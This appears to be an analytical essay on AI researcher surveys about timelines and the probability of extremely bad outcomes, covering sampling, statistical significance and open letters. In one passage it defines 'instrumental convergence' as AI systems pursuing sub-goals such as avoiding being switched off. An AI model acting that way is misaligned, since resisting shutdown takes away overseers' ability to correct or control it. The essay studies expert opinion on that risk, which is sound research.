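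In 2016, researchers made forecasts of AI progress that were too early for some games and robot skills and too late for coding and mathematics. They gave AI only a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition by 2031. The AI progress review *hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems had perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2026. The Olympiad is a different contest, but systems that solve all its problems can very probably match the best Putnam entrants too.

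The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the 2023 survey gave as examples of long-unsolved problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it "working with Claude", the company's AI model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the next day independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that all the steps were valid.

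This proof doesn't meet the exact wording of the 2023 milestone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the survey question was about what a laboratory could achieve within a year if it tried, not what one had already done. Williams also reports that OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September. Since two of these problems were solved within three months, the forecast of 2050 was very probably more than 20 years too late.

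The forecast for publishable theorems looks almost as poor, though the Riemann proof alone doesn't satisfy the wording of that question either. Researchers answered it nearly the same way in 2022 and 2023, so ChatGPT's launch between the two surveys had not made them expect such mathematics sooner. In 2023 they expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it reached either of the last two milestones in the table.

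If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of the events they expect with even odds by a given date should happen before that date. The size of the error in mathematics is therefore more informative than the fact that the events came early, though the exact size depends on how an analyst combines the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the 2023 questions on automating all tasks and all occupations and used medians instead of means. His date for an even chance of full automation was 2073, between the published dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

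### What a good or bad score says about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risks. If the accurate forecasters had agreed about those risks, there would have been a case for adopting their estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about small probabilities also apply here. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 3% chance, and another gives each a 0.38% chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks better, because her estimates gave that result a 68% chance and the first forecaster's gave it only 5%. It takes about 100 such cases to tell the two apart, and human extinction can't provide even one, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. Predictions about exam scores and laundry don't solve this problem,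 because they test how well people judge fairly likely events.

The errors in the mathematics forecasts show that AI researchers can be badly wrong about the abilities of AI systems, the part of the subject they know best. That is a reason to take a wider range of risk estimates seriously, both above and below 5%. The errors don't show whether 5% itself is too high or too low, because the impact question assumes that HLMI already exists and sets no deadline. A researcher could be wrong about the date by decades without having to change that answer. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare, which might raise the risk, but by how much is a separate judgment.

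### Whether researchers know the arguments about risk

The relevant expertise may be familiarity with research on AI catastrophes, which even excellent machine learning researchers can lack. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people to find out how many know that research and whether those who do are more worried.

Field e-mailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, but he also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers in his fellowship programme in Cambridge. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Field warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

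In Field's survey, only 21% of respondents said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" the term. In his table, 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% knew something about it. Although few knew the term well, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

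People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people were in the familiar group, so the 15% is about four people.

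Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. Worried people are also more likely to read about what worries them, which could also explain the correlation between knowledge and worry, as could a third factor. The few safety researchers in Field's sample knew the concepts and were much more worried than everyone else, so including them would create a correlation even if knowledge made no difference among the others. The correlation also doesn't settle whether the worry is justified, just as God's existence isn't settled by the fact that people who know a lot of theology are more likely to believe in God.

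Field's survey also included an experiment that tested whether ignorance of the arguments causes scepticism. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance were the main cause, the warnings should have made readers more worried. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The test was weak, because only 87 people continued past the reading and each text took less than five minutes to read. A larger experiment could give some researchers several hours of the best arguments on both sides and ask for their estimates again months later.

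## Whether opinion changed over time

The median probability that AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, but other answers in the same surveys changed considerably, and not all in the same direction.

### What moved between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts can compare its survey waves because it has asked nearly identical questions each time. In the table, the row on probabilities of 50% or more comes from Grace, who plotted every answer to the impact question. The other rows come from the journal paper by Grace and colleagues. A dash marks a figure that neither source gives.

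| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 50% | 3% | 9% | – |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year with an even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

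Researchers became gloomier between 2016 and 2022. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome halved, and the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance tripled. The tripling is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 250 of the 352 people who took part in 2016 answered the question, the gap is about 3.7 standard errors, and chance rarely produces a gap of more than two. People leaving the 2022 survey early can't explain the tripling either. Even if all 179 respondents who never answered the impact question would have given less than 50%, the 2022 figure would still be 7%.

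Support for AI safety research also grew. The rise from 49% to 68% is almost four standard errors, while the further rise to 70% could easily be due to chance. The question asked how much society should prioritise this research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", so someone who had always wanted the same amount of it might have answered "more" in 2016 and "about the same" in 2023 if the field had grown in between. In that case, the figures understate how far opinion moved. Respondents could also want more safety research without worrying about extinction, because the examples they read included policy research and work on making algorithms easier to interpret.

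Respondents in 2022 and 2023 also rated the problem described in Stuart Russell's argument as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents had in 2016.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's launch, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, after shifting by only one year in the previous six. The 2023 respondents were evidently not just repeating the field's old opinions. Although they expected HLMI sooner than the 2022 respondents had, they gave lower probabilities to an extremely bad outcome.

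### How a steady median hides these changes

The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2022, while the share of respondents who put that chance at 50% or more tripled. The median could stay the same because it doesn't depend on how high the answers above it are.

Heaping can also hide a change near the middle. In 2022, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more. If another three in every hundred had moved from 5% to 10%, the median would have doubled, and journalists would have reported a sharp rise in concern. In 2023, only 38% answered 10% or more, while 42% answered below 5%. The median was then closer to falling than to rising, but about another eight in every hundred would have had to answer below 5% for it to fall.

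The mean fell by five points that year. If the only change had been a tenth of respondents moving from 10% to 5%, it would have fallen by half a point, so very high answers must have become rarer or less extreme.

Grace and colleagues describe this as a slight shift away from extreme outcomes, good or bad, but nearly all of the shift was away from the bad extreme. The mean for an extremely good outcome fell only from 24% to 23%, while the means for "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" each rose by 3 percentage points.

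### Whether the fall from 48% to 38% was real

The standard error of a difference between two shares is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, it is √(0.48 × 0.52/559 + 0.38 × 0.62/2,704), or 2.3 percentage points, so the fall of 10 points is more than four standard errors. If opinion among the people who answer such surveys had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand pairs of surveys.

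Chance does not explain the fall, but a change in who answered might. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents never answered the impact question, compared with 3% in 2023. It is hard to believe that these missing answers explain the whole fall. That would require only about 7% of the people who skipped the question or left before reaching it to have held the view that 48% of those who answered did.

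The survey also expanded from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues write that the 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample. However, the table they cite compares only predicted dates, and has no data on extinction or extremely bad outcomes. Authors from the old and new venues differed by about three months on HLMI, about six years on the full automation of labour, and less than six months on most tasks. People who agree on when HLMI will arrive may still disagree about how dangerous it will be, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new venues lowered the figure.

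If 48% of NeurIPS and ICML authors had still given 10% or more in 2023, only 24% of the other participants could have done so. A difference that large between neighbouring conferences would be surprising. But the missing answers in 2022 and the new venues in 2023 could together explain the drop. Suppose a quarter of the people with missing answers would have given at least 10%, and just under a third of authors from the new venues did so. Then the true share among NeurIPS and ICML authors was about 42% in both years, and it's possible that nobody changed their mind. Grace and colleagues could test the effect of the new venues by publishing the 2023 answers to the impact question for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone.

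The mean answers to the extinction questions hardly moved, which makes a real change of opinion less likely. The average change across the two versions was a fall of 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8 if the answers to both versions were as spread out in both years as Kauk found for the general version in 2023. A fall of 5 points, like the one on the impact question, is well outside that range.

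This also counts against the other explanations, because drop-outs and new venues should have affected the extinction questions as well. One remaining possibility is the order of the questions. In 2023, half of the respondents rated the new list of worrying scenarios before they reached the impact question, which changed the question's context even if its wording stayed the same. Comparing the 2022 answers with those of the other half would show whether the list made a difference. Until someone makes that comparison, the fall is better evidence that the 48% figure was fragile than that researchers became less worried.

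### The 2019 survey that does not fit

The constant 5% figure leaves out a 2019 survey. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 responded. They also recontacted the 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey. Across both groups, 373 people answered the impact question. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, and their mean was 7%.

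The difference between 2% and 5% is too large to be just another effect of round numbers. At least half of the 2019 respondents answered 2% or less, while at most 42% did in 2023, a gap of nearly three standard errors. The 2019 sample does not obviously explain the difference either, since the survey drew on the same venues as in 2016 and had almost the same response rate, 20%.

The definition of HLMI is a better candidate explanation. Zhang and colleagues told their new respondents to imagine machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a lower bar than the "every task" in AI Impacts' definition, and less powerful machines would give respondents less reason to fear an extremely bad outcome.

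The 2019 survey partly tests whether the change in definition affected answers, because people from the 2016 survey received the old definition again. Zhang and colleagues scored each person's answer by weighting the five outcomes from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad). They found no significant difference between the two groups' scores, so they combined the groups. But the score is not very sensitive to changes in the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome. If a respondent moves 3 percentage points from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad", the score changes by only 0.03. The difference between the 2016 and 2019 surveys was itself only 0.07, from 0.52 to 0.59. The group with the old definition was also small, with at most 84 people. Publishing each group's median for "extremely bad" would allow a more direct test, though a rough one with so few people.

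The new wording is still a simpler explanation than a dip in concern that had reversed by 2022. The other questions could also have affected the answers, since the 2019 survey asked researchers about the ethics and governance of AI and about immigration.

Which survey stands out also depends on whether medians or means are compared. The 2019 survey has the unusual median, but the 2022 survey has the unusual mean, at 14% compared with 7% in 2019 and 9% in 2023.

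The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20% in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, so the drop to 10% probably came after 2019. The looser definition used in 2019 is unlikely to have hidden an earlier drop, because it covered weaker machines, which should also give people less reason to expect rapid human flourishing.

### Separate samples and panels

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave, so its surveys can show how the field's opinion moves but not whether any individual's opinion changed. When the share of worried researchers falls from 48% to 38%, ten in every hundred may have become less worried, or 30 may have become less worried and 20 more worried. It is also possible that nobody changed their mind, and that less worried people replaced some of the worried researchers who left the field.

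Replacement on that scale is realistic because the field has grown so fast. The surveyors listed 1,634 NeurIPS and ICML authors from the 2015 meetings and roughly 8,500 from the 2021 meetings, and they invited half of the 2021 authors. Even if every author from 2015 had published there again in 2021, they would have made up only about a fifth of the 2021 list.

Support for safety research could therefore have risen without any researcher changing their mind. If the fifth of researchers who were already in the field in 2015 still supported it at the 2016 rate of 49%, and 73% of newcomers did, the overall share would be 68%. Newcomers could also raise the field's average estimate of the risk of catastrophe without any established researcher changing theirs. In 2023, respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field were less likely than others to give an extremely bad outcome at least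 a 5% chance.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the 352 respondents from 2016 again to see whether individuals had changed their minds. Of these, 84 replied, and the earlier and later forecasts of 49 could be matched. The date by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. Between the separate 2016 and 2019 samples, analysed in the same way, it moved only from 2058 to 2060. Established researchers may have come to expect HLMI later while newcomers kept the field's overall forecast steady, but with only 49 people the shift could easily be chance.

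Zhang and colleagues combined the panel with the new respondents in all their analyses of the impact question, so they do not report how many people raised or lowered their own estimate of an extremely bad outcome.

Panels also lose members, and the people who drop out differ from those who stay. Of the people who did not reply in 2019, 29% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who replied. People with first degrees from Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk in 2023. A panel of 2016 respondents also excludes everyone who joined the field later, so it can't show what researchers in the field think now.

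The two designs work best together. AI Impacts could send each new survey to a fresh sample and to everyone who took part in the last one. The team could then see whether returning respondents had changed their minds, and use the fresh sample to measure the effect of newcomers. If 1,000 of the 2,778 people who responded in 2023 answered again, the team could count how many had raised their risk estimates from below 10% to above it, and how many had done the reverse.

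### The 2024 wave and later surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results still seem to be unpublished as of December 2026. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked the Effective Altruism Forum for newer surveys that matched the 5% figure, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, and AI Impacts also described them as coming soon in its FAQ on the survey's methods.

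Other researchers have had to rely on data from 2023. Kauk's comparison of language models with AI researchers, which appeared in November 2026, uses the answers from October 2023, and so does *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The 5% figure is now three years old and predates the AI proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. Researchers may have become more or less worried since then.

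The survey at University College London in 2024 had no question about the probability of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). He presents this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

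In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty percent chose "somewhat slower" and 5% chose "much slower", while 27% preferred the current speed and 39% wanted faster progress.

The difference between these two results, 35% and more than half, does not establish that opinion changed, because the questions were different. In 2023, respondents were asked about all AI progress, told to assume that any change would affect every project equally, and not given stopping as an option. A researcher could also be content with the overall pace and still want the leading companies to slow down. Repeating the 2023 question would help show whether opinion has changed. Neither question measures how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone might want to slow AI down because of its effects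 on jobs or elections.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is better suited to tracking opinion because it questions a panel of experts repeatedly. If the institute asks the same experts the same question before and after a major advance, it can see who changed their mind. But the panel is not a sample of everyone who publishes at the main AI conferences. A panel median of 8% in 2026, for example, would not show that the field had moved up from 5% in 2023, because the panel might have answered 8% in 2023 as well.

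### Why signatures cannot fill the gap

With no recent survey of the same kind, people may look to open letters. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version of the letter lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026) reported a higher total on 29 July in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

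A letter shows that its signatories were willing to endorse it in public, which is informative when they include the chief scientist of OpenAI. But a letter records only agreement, and the number of signatures cannot be expressed as a share of the people asked, as the number of survey responses can. An employee who does not sign may disagree, fear for their job, dislike one sentence or never have seen the letter.

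The number of signatures also depends on publicity and time. If 30 more people sign overnight, the letter has probably reached more people, but nobody has necessarily become more worried. Some people also sign for strategic reasons. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter helps establish common knowledge that AI companies may need to coordinate. Someone could sign for that reason with almost any estimate of the risk.

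Successive open letters can't establish a trend either, because they asked for different things. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for the means to slow AI development, while the best-known letter of 2023 demanded an actual pause. A researcher whose views hadn't changed could reasonably have refused to sign in 2023 and signed in 2026.
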